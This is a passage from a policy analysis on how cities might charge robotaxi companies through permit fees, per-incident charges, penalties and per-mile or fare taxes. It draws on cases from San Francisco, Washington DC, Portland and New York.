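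Suppose a state put a 5 percent tax on chatbot subscriptions because court clerks were struggling with machine-written filings. If it taxed neither paralegals nor books of legal forms, a chatbot company could argue that the tax violates the Internet Tax Freedom Act by singling out a similar service sold over the internet. The state would reply that nothing sold offline is similar enough to a chatbot for the comparison to hold. Both arguments are plausible, and the outcome could depend on how narrowly a court defined the service. In 2013 the Illinois Supreme Court relied on the Act to strike down a law that made retailers collect tax on sales referred by websites, because the state did not treat referrals from print and broadcast advertising the same way. Companies have also used the Act to challenge Maryland's tax on digital advertising.

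The Act does not count a fee for a specific privilege, service or benefit as a tax, so a fee that only recovers costs is safer than a charge meant to raise revenue. A tax that treats online and offline services alike is also safer. Robotaxi rides may count as electronic commerce because passengers buy them through an app, but a city can avoid the problem by applying any tax to rides booked by phone or hailed on the street as well. A charge for clearing a stalled car should not raise this problem, because it does not depend on how the passenger booked.

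### Britain and the European Union

British public bodies also need legal authority to charge. In 1991 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, stopped a London borough from charging developers for advice before they applied for planning permission, because no statute allowed it. Treasury guidance normally sets fees at the full cost of the service, and a charge above cost is likely to count as a tax. Police may bill for "special police services", such as officers inside a football stadium. But in 2017 the Court of Appeal ruled that Ipswich Town football club did not have to pay for policing the public streets outside its ground. A robotaxi company would probably argue on the same grounds that it did not have to pay for police who dealt with a car that stalled in the road.

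The European Union has gone further in billing technology companies for their own supervision. Its Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms and search engines pay an annual fee toward the European Commission's supervision costs, up to 0.05 percent of a company's worldwide net income. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had adopted its method of calculation in the wrong kind of legal act. The court kept the decisions in effect for up to a year to give the Commission time to correct the mistake.

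### A robotaxi charge under the four tests

Suppose a California city wants to charge robotaxi companies $386 each time a fire engine has to stop to clear one of their cars. That covers $286 for half an hour of a four-person crew's time and $100 toward the cost of an analyst who handles 2,000 incidents a year.

The city first has to show that it has the power to impose the charge. A company would argue that a charge on robotaxis alone regulates them, which is the state's job. The city would do better to charge the owner of any vehicle that a crew has to move because nobody at the scene can or will move it. That wording would also give a Texas city its best chance, though still not a good one. Portland has a stronger case because its rule already provides for permits and fees.

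Applying the charge to all vehicles also helps it qualify as a fee. Proposition 26's exception for services applies only if the service isn't also provided to people who don't pay. If firefighters push other people's stalled cars aside for free, the robotaxi company can argue that the exception doesn't apply. The exception for permits is little help to a city that doesn't issue them, and San Francisco's proposed incident fee faces the same problem.

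The charge could also be too high. If incidents turn out to average 15 minutes, the city will collect $772,000 a year but spend only $485,500, and it can't justify the difference as cost recovery. It should bill for the time its crews actually spend, at about $9.50 a minute, and recalculate the analyst's share each year.

Under the rule on emergency services, the council must authorize the charge in an ordinance before anyone sends a bill. A company might still argue that only the state can change the rule, so a state law like the one for drunk drivers would be safer. The charge would also miss some costs. A crew that moves a robotaxi arguably does its owner a service, but an ambulance crew stuck behind one does not, so the city would struggle to recover the ambulance time lost in the December outage through a service fee and would have to rely on a fine.

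The last test is the easiest for this charge to pass. The city isn't attaching the charge to a land-use permit, so the Sheetz test doesn't apply, and billing by the minute ties each payment to the cost of the incident. The city should still leave out calls the company didn't cause.

None of this would let the city charge for the time that bus passengers and other drivers lose, which made up $450 of the $600 corrective tax in the earlier example. A California city would need voters' approval to collect that part, and probably the legislature's too.

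## Setting permit fees and charges per incident

A city can recover the costs priced above from robotaxi companies in two ways. A permit fee pays for supervising a company whether or not its cars cause incidents, while a charge per incident pays for the crew that deals with a particular car. Cities tried several designs for permit fees in 2018, when shared scooters and dockless bikes arrived.

### What cities charged scooter and bike companies

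San Francisco's first scooter program had a $5,000 application fee and a permit fee of $25,000 a year. Each permit holder also paid $10,000 into a fund for repairing public property. Twelve companies applied, and the city gave permits to two, Scoot and Skip. If all twelve paid the application fee, the city took in $110,000 in the first year, apart from the repair fund. At an assumed $120 an hour for a transportation planner, that pays for about 920 hours, or roughly three-fifths of one employee's working year. Choosing among the applicants could have used up most of those hours, leaving few for inspecting sidewalks. Lime, which did not get a permit, also asked a court to halt the program, which created work for the city's lawyers.

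Portland, Oregon, relied more on charges for use. In its four-month trial, companies paid $250 to apply, $5,000 for a permit and 25 cents for each trip. Riders took 700,369 trips, so the trip charge raised about $175,000, while the fixed fees from three companies raised less than $16,000. A trip charge brings in more money as a program grows, but less when ridership falls. If bad weather had halved the number of trips, Portland would have collected about $88,000 less and still needed nearly the same staff.

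Seattle expected its bike-share program to cost about $1 million a year and planned to let four companies put out 5,000 bikes each, so it set the fee at $250,000 per company, or $50 a bike. Only three companies applied, and with full fleets they would have paid $750,000, a quarter less than the budget. One company that left, ofo, blamed the fee, although it was pulling out of most American cities that summer.

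To find out whether a city recovered its costs, someone has to compare the year's revenue with the hours staff actually spent on the program, because the fee schedule alone can't show this.

### Working out a permit fee

To set a fee, a city lists the tasks involved in supervising the companies and calculates the cost of the hours they take. It then decides which tasks grow with the number of companies and which grow with the number of cars. It also has to forecast both numbers and correct the forecast every year.

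The example below assumes four robotaxi companies with 200 cars each. It uses the $199 hourly rate of a San Francisco fire inspector and the $115,000 that the California Senate Appropriations Committee expected the state to spend on writing rules, spread over three years. All the hours are also assumed.

| Task | Hours a year | Cost a year | Grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | | $38,333 | Neither |
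| Planning and drills with emergency crews | 500 | $99,500 | Neither |
| Fee accounting and appeals | 300 | $59,700 | Neither |
| Reviewing applications, 400 hours each, every three years | 533 | $106,133 | Companies |
| Checking quarterly data reports, 40 hours each | 640 | $127,360 | Companies |
| Complaints and inspections, 2 hours per car | 1,600 | $318,400 | Cars |
| Total | 3,573 | $749,426 | |

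The table leaves out the time that fire and police crews spend on stalled cars, because a charge per incident would cover it and companies shouldn't pay for it twice.

These costs suggest fees of $79,600 per application, about $81,200 a year per company, and $398 a year per car. A company with 200 cars would pay about $562,000 over three years, or $937 per car per year.

A single fee would be simpler but would shift costs between companies. If the city charged only a fee of $937 per car, a company with 20 cars would pay $18,700 a year, while reviewing its application and checking its reports would cost the city about $58,000 a year. If the city instead divided the whole budget equally among the companies, the same company would pay $187,000 a year, or more than $9,000 a car. A fee per trip would track the city's costs poorly, since its work hardly changes when the same cars carry more passengers.

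The forecast of how many companies will come matters as much as the estimate of hours. Suppose only two companies come, with 100 cars each. The city saves on applications, reports and complaints, but it still has to write the rules and run the drills, so it ends the year about $99,000 short. Recalculating for two companies would raise each one's annual fee from about $81,000 to $131,000. That could drive one out and leave the other with an even larger bill, so a city may do better to pay part of the fixed cost from its general budget for the first few years. If more companies come than expected, the city should lower the next year's fees by the surplus so that it doesn't collect more than its costs.

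### The District of Columbia's $6 million

In May 2026 Charles Allen, who chairs the District of Columbia council's transportation committee, introduced a bill to allow commercial robotaxis. The Council of the District of Columbia's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026), B26-0684, would have charged a company a nonrefundable $1 million to apply and $5 million for a three-year permit. The company could have run 200 cars until the District approved a plan for a larger fleet. For 200 cars over three years, the two fees come to $10,000 per car per year.

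Neither the bill nor Allen's covering letter contains an estimate of what supervising a company would cost, but the bill contains enough detail to test the figures. The District's transportation department would have had 90 days to decide on a complete application, and could have refused it on only three grounds. At $199 an hour, $1 million pays for about 5,000 hours of work. Ten people would have to work on nothing else for the full 90 days to spend that many hours on one application.

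The permit fee is just as hard to justify by the District's costs. Together, the two fees would pay for more than six full-time employees per company for three years. Four companies would have paid $24 million, over ten times the example program's cost of $2.2 million. The District might need more staff than the example assumes to plan for motorcades and frequent demonstrations, but it would need more than ten times the hours to justify the fees.

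Renewing a permit would have cost $1.5 million, a quarter of the $6 million initial fee. A lower renewal fee makes sense where the first permit involves setup costs. But a department writes its rules only once, and the second company to apply would also have paid $6 million.

The bill's spending rules show that Allen expected a surplus. After paying for the program, the District would have given half of the remaining money to public transit and half to retraining ride-hail drivers. The council could raise more than the program cost, but a fixed sum gives a company no reason to prevent stalls.

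The best argument for a high fee is that the fleet cap would have made permits valuable. A company with one of the few permits would have faced less competition, and the public could reasonably ask for a share of that advantage. An auction would have shown what a permit was worth. The bill instead set a fee without evidence of what a permit would cost the District or be worth to a company.

Fischer and Reinstein (2026), in *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns*, list the fees among the provisions that witnesses at the July hearing found controversial. The law firm Sidley also criticized the "steep cost" of operating in the District in *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles*. Waymo's main complaint was the cap on its fleet, according to Axios' *Waymo expects D.C. robotaxi talks to continue this summer* (2026). AutoTechInsight's *Uber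 opposes Washington, DC, robo-taxi bill over Waymo monopoly concerns* reported that Uber opposed the bill because it could have given Waymo a de facto monopoly. Large fixed fees would have added to that risk. For a company that started with 20 cars, $6 million comes to $100,000 per car per year. Applicants would also have needed 250,000 miles of testing in the District, which favored companies already testing there.

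On November 10, Allen unveiled a revised version that cut the application fee to $15,000 and replaced the $5 million with $750 per vehicle (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). A company with 200 cars would have paid $165,000 over three years if the $750 was due once, or $465,000 if it was due every year. Both amounts are below the $562,000 in the example, though the revised bill's mileage tax would also have helped fund the program.

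The department's workload grew while the fees fell. The revised bill gave the District new duties, such as limiting the hours of remote operators, and treated an application as approved if the department missed its deadline. Given the added work, a fee cut of more than 90 percent makes it hard to believe that either figure came from a cost study.

The committee voted the bill down on November 12 (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). The District still has no permit or permit fee for commercial robotaxis. A new bill could keep the old one's requirement that companies report every quarter how many cars needed physical removal and how long each removal took. A year of those reports would give the District a much better basis for a fee.

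### Charging for each incident

Cities have charged for unnecessary emergency calls for decades, mostly for false burglar alarms. A US Justice Department guide for police estimated that officers responded to about 36 million alarm activations in 2002, at a cost of $1.8 billion, or about $50 per call. It estimated that 94 to 98 percent of the activations were false. Many cities allow each property a few free false alarms a year, then charge for each additional one, often at a rising rate. This way, people aren't charged for an occasional mistake, but a business with a faulty alarm has a reason to repair it.

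In 2000, Salt Lake City police stopped answering most burglar alarms until a private guard had checked the property, and alarm dispatches fell by about 90 percent. A city could likewise ask a robotaxi company to send its own employee to a stalled car before anyone calls the police, but it could not safely do so when a passenger might be having a heart attack.

California's charge for drunk drivers, by contrast, depends on fault. A public agency can bill a driver who was under the influence, drove negligently and caused an incident that needed an emergency response. The bill covers the reasonable cost of the response, including responders' pay, up to $12,000. A city that copied this rule for robotaxis would have to prove negligence each time, which could cost far more than half an hour of a fire crew's time. It would be cheaper to bill whenever a crew has to move a car, with exceptions such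 as a crash that another driver caused.

San Francisco Supervisor Connie Chan has proposed a charge that resembles both precedents. In July 2026 Chan described a "cost recovery fee" for cases where a robotaxi causes a false emergency report or impedes an emergency response, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). The city attorney was drafting the ordinance, and Chan's office hoped it would take effect before the end of the year. Later that month Chan was still working on the draft and wanted a full account of how the cars had affected emergencies, according to Chinn's *San Francisco officials back robotaxi federal bill following Waymo incidents*. Chan does not appear to have introduced the ordinance by early December.

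The station's headline calls the charge a fine, but Chan described a cost recovery fee. The difference matters most when a car impedes a response, because a service fee probably couldn't recover the cost of the crew's lost time, as with the ambulance in the December outage. That part of the proposal would therefore fit better in a law with penalties.

The city would also need better records. A fire department spokesman, Mariano Elias, told ABC7 San Francisco that officers had written 31 internal reports about driverless cars over the years. At the $386 per incident calculated earlier, charging for all 31 would have brought in about $12,000. Elias also described fire engines coming nose to nose with a Waymo that had detected the siren and stopped in place. The crew may lose a minute or less, and an ordinance has to state whether a delay that short counts as an incident.

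The fee could be uneconomic if there are few incidents. The $386 included $100 for an analyst who handles 2,000 incidents a year. If the fire department had only the 156 robotaxi calls a year estimated earlier, that analyst, at $200,000 a year, would cost about $1,280 per incident, more than four times the cost of the crew's half hour. A city with so few incidents should add the work to an existing billing office, such as the one that sends ambulance bills.

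False reports are a harder case, because a call that proves unnecessary may still have been right to make. Only about 3 percent of calls about sleeping robotaxi passengers end with a trip to the hospital. If each check takes two staff-hours at an assumed $150 an hour, it costs the city $300. At the federal value of $13.2 million for a statistical life, the check is worth the cost if the call has more than a 1 in 44,000 chance of preventing a death. A city should therefore want most of these calls to continue, but it should want companies to try harder to wake the passenger first. The fee could apply only when a company skips steps that it agreed on with the fire department, such as sounding an alarm inside the car, and should never depend on whether the passenger turned out to be ill.

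### Penalties under SB 1246

California's SB 1246 allows penalties far above a city's costs. From July 2028, a company can owe up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks an ambulance, fire truck or police car for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician, and up to $5,000 for other violations, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The $10,000 maximum is about 35 times the cost of half an hour of a fire crew's time. The law also includes a cost recovery fee, under which the state's police training commission may charge manufacturers enough to cover its reasonable costs of approving their training materials, according to the bill summary on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site.

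Conklin argued that the bill would keep taxpayers from paying to move stalled cars, but taxpayers will still pay for blockages shorter than 30 minutes. The 30-minute threshold also gives a company a strong reason to arrive just before the deadline, but no reason to arrive after five minutes instead of twenty.

The March 2026 version was more gradual. It set charges of $1,000 for a drivable car that obstructed the road for more than five minutes, $5,000 for any obstruction over 30 minutes, and $10,000 for interfering with an emergency, however briefly, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. It also required a technician on the scene within ten minutes. The companies called that infeasible because some stretches of California highway run for more than 60 miles between exits. Their objection was right for remote highways but not for San Francisco, where distances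 are much shorter. The final law leaves it to the Department of Motor Vehicles to set reasonable response times, and the department could set shorter ones for dense cities.

A fee for each minute of crew time would cover incidents shorter than 30 minutes, which the penalty does not. At the $9.50 a minute calculated earlier, a company would owe $95 after ten minutes and $285 after thirty, so it would save money by arriving sooner. The penalty would then apply to the worst cases. If a city collected both the fee and the penalty for one incident, it should deduct the fee from the costs it reports as unpaid.

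To collect the penalty, a city attorney or county counsel has to sue. The court decides the amount, which goes to the city or county that brought the case. If a case takes 60 hours of a lawyer's time at $250 an hour, it costs $15,000. That is more than the city could win for one blocked ambulance, unless the court also makes the company pay the city's legal costs. A suit over five cars in one evening could bring $50,000 and would be worth filing. The penalty will probably matter most after large failures like the December 2025 outage, and seldom for single cars.

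The bill's author and its sponsor, the union SEIU California, wanted cities to enforce the penalties much like traffic tickets, according to the Judiciary Committee's analysis. The committee's staff replied that a court would probably not read the March text that way.

### Waymo's parking tickets

Parking fines are much easier to collect than costs the city has to sue for, and an officer can write a ticket in minutes. San Francisco gave Waymo 4,178 parking tickets in 2025 and another 4,131 in 2026 through July 19, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fines came to $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. The total is more than 60 times the high estimate of the city's staff costs from the December outage.

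The fines have had no obvious effect on Waymo's parking. Its cars received about 80 tickets a week in 2025 and about 145 a week in 2026, an increase of 80 percent. Its Bay Area fleet grew by only about half, from more than 800 cars in August 2025 to more than 1,200. Stricter enforcement or a shift of cars into the city could explain some of the difference. Waymo says it is cooperating with the city and learning from its cars' mistakes.

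If the fleet averaged 1,000 cars, the fines came to $1.70 per car per day. A company can treat that as an ordinary cost of picking up passengers where they want. Even if the city raised the fines, parking tickets would be a poor substitute for a charge for blocking fire engines, because a car in a loading zone can get a ticket without delaying anyone, and a car that stalls in front of an ambulance may leave before a parking officer arrives.

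### Could charges discourage calls for help?

A company charged for every stoppage has a reason not to report some of them. Suppose it owes $386 for a stoppage it reports, and $386 plus a penalty for one it hides and the city discovers. In San Francisco on December 20, 2025, people reported 42 of an estimated 139 incidents, or about 30 percent. At that rate of detection, the penalty has to exceed about $900 for reporting to cost less on average. If the city found only one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed about $3,500. A penalty close to SB 1246's $5,000 limit for other violations would be enough in both cases, if a court imposed it for concealment.

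A city can remove most of the temptation to withhold incident reports by billing for the minutes city crews spend instead of for each report. A company that gives early notice and sends its own technician will then usually owe less than one that waits for a firefighter to find the car. Reports that involve no public staff time should be free.

Charging for calls about people carries a greater danger because it can discourage them from seeking help. Milwaukee used to charge landlords for police services when officers were called to a property too often. The sociologists Matthew Desmond and Nicol Valdez found in 2013 that many of the city's notices concerned domestic violence, and that most of the landlords in those cases evicted the tenants or threatened to. Tenants learned not to call the police, even though the landlords received the bill. A robotaxi company could similarly pass its charges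 on to passengers, so an ordinance should forbid that and exempt any call that a passenger makes or asks for.

Firefighters and police officers don't pay the charge, so it gives them no direct reason to avoid asking a company for help. But they may avoid asking if each request leads to a long form or a day at an appeal hearing. A department that keeps the money could also come to depend on it and send crews to cars that the company was about to clear. Putting the money into the city's general fund would weaken that incentive.

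No city has charged robotaxi companies this way for long enough to show how they respond, but a city can prepare a test. It needs a list of incidents that doesn't depend on the companies, built from 311 calls, bus locations and a random sample of emergency calls. Suppose a company reported 60 of 100 incidents on the list in the year before the fee and 40 of 100 in the year after. The drop of 20 percentage points has a 95 percent margin of error of about 14 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If the list became shorter while the company still reported 60 percent of the incidents on it, the cars were probably causing less trouble. Comparing the results with those from a city that has the same company but no fee would help separate the fee's effect from that of software updates.

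For calls about sleeping passengers, cities should track how many lead to hospital trips. If calls fall by half and hospital trips stay the same, the company has become better at telling who needs an ambulance. If hospital trips also fall, it may be leaving sick people without help. But Austin's 99 calls in nine months imply only about three hospital trips, too few for one city to detect a change within a year. Cities would have to pool their records, and until they have enough, they should leave medical calls out of the charge.

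## Charging for the use of roads and curbs

Permit fees and incident charges don't account for the burden a robotaxi places on other people when nothing goes wrong. Even a car that never stalls takes up road space and slows whoever is behind it when it stops for a passenger. Cities have charged Uber and Lyft for this through taxes on fares and trips, and in 2026 the District of Columbia considered a tax on every mile a robotaxi drives. An analyst needs an estimate of how much delay the cars add before judging any of these rates.

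### Estimating the cost of congestion

Delay is the difference between how long a drive takes and how long it would take on an empty road. The congestion cost of a group of vehicles is the extra hours of delay they add, multiplied by the value of an hour. GPS data makes total delay easy to measure, but calculating the extra delay also requires an estimate of how much there would have been without those vehicles.

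Erhardt, Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*, estimated what San Francisco's traffic would have been in 2016 without ride-hailing. They used the county's travel model, which simulates the daily trips of about 7.5 million Bay Area residents and was fitted to 2010, when Uber and Lyft barely existed. They ran it with the population, jobs and roads of 2016 to account for the city's growth.

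To locate the actual ride-hail cars, the researchers recorded the positions of available vehicles in the two companies' apps every five seconds for six weeks. A car that vanished from the app had probably accepted a passenger, and it reappeared where the passenger got out. The researchers compared speeds in 2010 and 2016 on about 1,450 stretches of road at five times of day to see whether traffic had slowed most where ride-hail cars were most common.

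| Average weekday on the roads studied | 2010 | 2016, simulated without ride-hailing | 2016, with ride-hailing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle miles | 4.92 million | 5.28 million | 5.56 million |
| Hours of delay | 64,863 | 79,449 | 105,377 |
| Average speed (mph) | 24.0 | 22.9 | 20.9 |

Delay rose 62 percent in six years, compared with 22 percent in a simulation of the city without ride-hailing, so ride-hailing accounts for nearly two-thirds of the increase. Each ride-hail car on a road replaced only about 0.31 other vehicles. Pickups and drop-offs also slowed traffic, each disrupting the curb lane on major streets for an average of 145 seconds. Getting in or out takes about a minute, but traffic takes time to recover afterward.

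Uber argued that delivery trucks or tourists could have caused the slowdown. The tourism argument is weak because the 22 percent growth in visitor numbers might have added only up to 1 percent to trips within the city, while ride-hailing made up 15 percent of vehicle trips. The researchers had no data to rule out a rise in deliveries, but trucks could explain the pattern only if truck traffic had grown on the same streets and at the same hours as ride-hail traffic.

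A more general weakness is that the model assumes people of a given age, income and job travel as they did in 2010, so any change in habits that it missed could look like an effect of ride-hailing. Three of the six authors also worked for the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, whose announcement, *Our latest research on ride-hail vehicles and congestion*, mentions a planned ballot measure to tax the rides. The team published its data, so critics could check the work. The finding that ride-hailing slowed San Francisco's traffic is convincing, but the exact share is less certain and may not hold in a less dense city.

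The study reports delay in hours, not dollars. At the $20 an hour used earlier for drivers' time, and assuming one person per vehicle, the extra 25,928 hours cost about $519,000 each weekday. Ride-hail cars drove roughly 406,000 miles a day on those roads, so each mile cost about $1.28 in delay. Excluding the delay to the ride-hail cars themselves lowers this to about $1.

That dollar is an average for a crowded city on weekdays. A mile at 3 a.m. costs almost nothing, while a downtown mile at 5 p.m. costs more than a dollar because each extra car slows traffic more when a road is nearly full. The cost also depends on the baseline, so a robotaxi adds no congestion if it replaces an Uber that would have driven just as far.

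The Institute for Progress argues that robotaxis won't materially increase congestion in the District, because even 2,400 of them would be less than 0.5 percent of the cars there at midday. Coalition for Smarter Growth's *Support for the B26-0684* (2026) cites a synthesis of 26 studies in which shared autonomous vehicles raise a city's total traffic by 5.3 percent. Both could be right, because the first figure describes a small fleet and the second describes an effect of wider adoption. A small fleet causes less total delay, but that doesn't justify a low rate, because each mile driven on a crowded street delays other people just as much.

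### Ride-hail taxes in three cities

San Francisco taxes fares, Chicago taxes each trip and charges more downtown, and New York charges for trips that start in, end in or pass through the center of Manhattan. The table shows each charge as first introduced.

| Charge | Rate | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, January 2020 | 3.25% of the fare, or 1.5% for shared rides | $30–35 million a year |
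| Chicago, January 2020 | $1.25 a trip, or $0.65 shared; downtown on weekdays from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., $3.00 or $1.25 | $40 million a year more than the flat fee it replaced |
| New York State, February 2019 | $2.75 for an app-based trip touching Manhattan south of 96th Street, or $0.75 shared | About $400 million a year |
| New York toll program, January 2025 | A further $1.50 for an app-based trip touching Manhattan south of 60th Street | More than $500 million in 2025, mostly from tolls on other vehicles |

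San Francisco's tax covers robotaxis as well as Uber and Lyft and funds transit and street safety, according to the MIT Mobility Initiative. Rides in electric cars were also taxed at the lower rate through 2024, but a solo ride in one of Waymo's electric cars is now taxed at the full 3.25 percent. Chicago and New York charge for-hire trips without specifically mentioning robotaxis. Their charges would probably apply to a robotaxi booked through Uber, but for a company running its own app, that might depend on how the city or state licensed it.

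Nobody has isolated the effect of the first three charges on traffic. The pandemic sharply reduced traffic about ten weeks after San Francisco's and Chicago's charges began, and San Francisco collected far less than it had expected. Uber and Lyft also suspended shared rides in March 2020, which removed the option that Chicago's lower rate was meant to encourage. New York's surcharge was in effect for 13 months before the pandemic, but it started within a day of the city's minimum pay rule for drivers, which also raised fares.

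The best evidence comes from New York's 2025 program, which also tolls private cars and trucks. The transit authority estimates that about 11 percent fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year than would have without the tolls. Most drivers of private cars pay $9 to enter during the day, so the drop is weak evidence of what a $1.50 charge on an Uber ride does by itself.

In November 2024, San Francisco voted on a second tax, Proposition L, which would have charged ride-hail and robotaxi companies between 1 and 4.5 percent of their receipts from rides in the city. It would have raised about $25 million a year for the city's transit system. About 57 percent of voters approved it, which was enough to pass because it was a citizens' initiative. But Proposition M, an overhaul of business taxes on the same ballot, would cancel Proposition L if both passed and M received more votes. Both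 conditions were met, so the new tax never took effect.

### Waymo's empty miles and waiting time

A tax on fares raises nothing while a car drives without a passenger, and Waymo's cars often drive empty. *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analyzed the company's California filings from August 2023 through December 2025 and found that its cars carried a passenger for 53.6 percent of their miles. They drove the rest empty, either to reach the next passenger or to reposition while waiting for a request. In Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter*, Awad Abdelhalim, a transportation researcher at MIT, wrote that the cars had a passenger "only 54% of the time", but the study shows that this figure is a share of distance.

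Waymo's cars carry passengers for a smaller share of their time than of their miles, because a waiting car drives very little. Monthly filings compiled by Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks robotaxi data, show 36.6 million passenger miles in 2025, 9.0 million miles driven to pickups and 3.5 million hours of waiting. Assuming the cars averaged 15 miles an hour when moving, they carried passengers for about 37 percent of their time in service.

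The company has become more efficient when measured by distance. Its empty miles fell from about 5.1 per trip in August 2023 to 2.8 at the end of 2025, and in the first half of 2026 about 58 percent of its miles carried a passenger. Human-driven ride-hailing isn't clearly more efficient. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that more than 40 percent of its miles are empty, while Erhardt and colleagues cite 20 percent for San Francisco and about 50 percent for New York.

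The Eno article estimates the revenue governments lose because these cars buy no gasoline and don't pay to park. Its mileage figure matches the monthly filings, which add up to 66.7 million miles in 2025, or about 46,700 for each of the 1,429 cars Waymo had in California in August.

The fuel tax estimate also holds up, although the article describes it misleadingly. It says that "a similar number of Californians" driving SUVs at 22 miles per gallon would have paid more than $2.7 million. They would have paid about that much only if they had driven the same 66.7 million miles, using about 3 million gallons taxed at 89 cents a gallon, which is close to California's combined state and federal fuel taxes. The same number of ordinary drivers, who cover about a quarter of the distance, would have paid less than $700,000.

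Using an SUV for comparison favors the argument that robotaxis underpay. Hybrids that get 50 miles per gallon would have paid about $1.2 million in fuel tax. California also charges owners of newer electric cars a little over $100 a year in place of fuel tax, or roughly $160,000 for the whole fleet. The gap is therefore between about $1 million and $2.5 million, or roughly 2 to 4 cents a mile. Other electric vehicles also contribute less than fuel-burning cars, but the gap for a robotaxi is larger, mainly because it drives so much.

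The parking estimate is much weaker. The article multiplies the 3.5 million hours of waiting by downtown parking rates to get $17 million to $27 million, which implies $4.86 to $7.71 an hour. It counts all of those hours as "empty cruising" and says that, based on public information, the cars spent none of them in designated parking spaces. But the cars drove 21.0 million miles repositioning in those hours, an average of only 6 miles an hour. Even if the waiting time includes drives to pickups, the average is only 8.6 miles an hour. If the cars averaged 15 miles an hour while repositioning, they spent about 1.4 million hours doing so and stood still for the other 2.1 million. The monthly totals don't show whether they stood at a meter, on a residential street or in a company lot.

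A moving car occupies the road and leaves the parking space free for someone else, so parking prices are the wrong measure for it. They also don't apply when meters are off or on streets without meters, and much of what drivers pay to park downtown goes to private garages. If cars spent a quarter of their stationary hours in metered spaces while the meters were on, the lost revenue would be about $2.5 million to $4 million. The quarter is an assumption, which a city could replace with a real figure if companies reported where and when their cars wait.

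The moving cars may cost the public more than the parked ones. If a car circles at 15 miles an hour on a busy weekday and causes $1 of delay per mile, it costs other drivers $15 an hour, about twice the article's highest parking rate. The article's conclusion that governments should charge robotaxi fleets by the mile is stronger than its parking estimate.

### The District's 15 cents a mile

The District of Columbia bill would have put that idea into practice by taxing all miles driven by cars under a commercial permit, with or without a passenger. Allen wanted to discourage empty driving.

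The Innovation Majority, a policy newsletter, calculated the tax on a five-mile ride with a $15 fare. At 15 cents a mile, the tax is $0.75. The District also takes 6 percent of ride-hail companies' revenue, and the bill did not exempt robotaxis, so the company would probably have owed another $0.90. The $1.65 total is too low because it omits the miles driven to reach the passenger and to reposition the car before that.

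| Five-mile ride, $15 fare | Miles driven | Mileage or gasoline tax | 6% ride-hail tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi, passenger miles only | 5.0 | $0.75 | $0.90 | $1.65 |
| Robotaxi with 2.8 empty miles | 7.8 | $1.17 | $0.90 | $2.07 |
| Robotaxi with a passenger for 54% of miles | 9.3 | $1.39 | $0.90 | $2.29 |
| Gasoline Uber with 2.8 empty miles | 7.8 | $0.11 | $0.90 | $1.01 |
| Private gasoline car | 5.0 | $0.07 | None | $0.07 |

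The second row is probably the best estimate. Waymo's trips in California averaged only 3.5 miles with a passenger, and a longer ride doesn't need a proportionally longer drive to the pickup. The gasoline figures use the District's fuel tax of about 1.4 cents a mile and leave out the federal tax, which would add less than a cent a mile.

The two taxes would total $2.07, about 14 percent of the fare. The Innovation Majority calls the mileage fee "exorbitant" and notes that states testing mileage fees for human drivers have proposed 1 to 3 cents a mile. Those fees replace fuel taxes, so they are a fair comparison only for road upkeep. As a congestion charge, 15 cents a mile is low for a San Francisco weekday, when the delay came to about $1 a mile, and far too high for an empty street at night.

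Holland & Knight (2026) reported that industry witnesses objected to the rate at the July hearing, but Axios found that Waymo did not appear concerned about it. Rogers reported that the revised bill in November halved the rate to 7.5 cents. This would have lowered the total in the second row to about $1.49 if the 6 percent tax still applied. The bill failed in committee, so the District has no mileage tax on robotaxis.

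The Innovation Majority also argues that a lower rate could raise more money by attracting more service. A tax of 7.5 cents would raise as much as one of 15 cents only if robotaxis drove twice as far. Halving the tax saves about $0.59 on a $15 ride, or 4 percent, and a price cut that small won't double demand. The argument works only if the higher rate would have kept a company out of the District, and there is little sign of that in Waymo's reaction.

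### What each kind of charge discourages

Two rides show how differently these taxes work. The first is a two-mile trip downtown at 5 p.m. on a weekday, with a $12 fare. The second is a ten-mile trip outside downtown at 11 p.m., with a $25 fare. Each car carries one passenger and drives another 2.8 miles empty.

| Charge | Downtown, 5 p.m. | Outside downtown, 11 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's 3.25% of the fare | $0.39 | $0.81 |
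| Chicago's 2020 rates | $3.00 | $1.25 |
| New York's two charges combined | $4.25 | $0 |
| The District's proposed 15 cents a mile | $0.72 | $1.92 |

The rush-hour ride delays far more people, but the fare tax and the mileage tax both charge more for the late ride. Because the fare tax is a percentage, it rises when an app raises prices at busy times, so it follows congestion a little. But it also falls when a company discounts rides to win customers, even though the cars take up just as much road.

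A flat charge per trip mainly discourages short rides, including some that people would otherwise make on foot or by bus. It does not discourage empty miles, since a car that circles for an hour before a pickup owes the same as one that waits around the corner. Business and community groups at the District's hearing asked for a per-trip fee in place of the mileage tax. That would have been simpler but would have removed Allen's intended incentive to reduce empty driving.

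A charge per mile gives companies a reason to shorten the drive to each pickup and to park between rides. Fifteen cents a mile may be too little to make them park downtown. At 15 miles an hour, circling would cost $2.25 an hour in tax, less than half the lowest parking rate implied by the Eno article. Matching that rate would take a tax of about 32 cents a mile, though a lower tax might be enough because companies also pay for electricity and wear. A city that makes circling more expensive also needs to provide places for the cars to wait, or they may stop in bus zones and get tickets.

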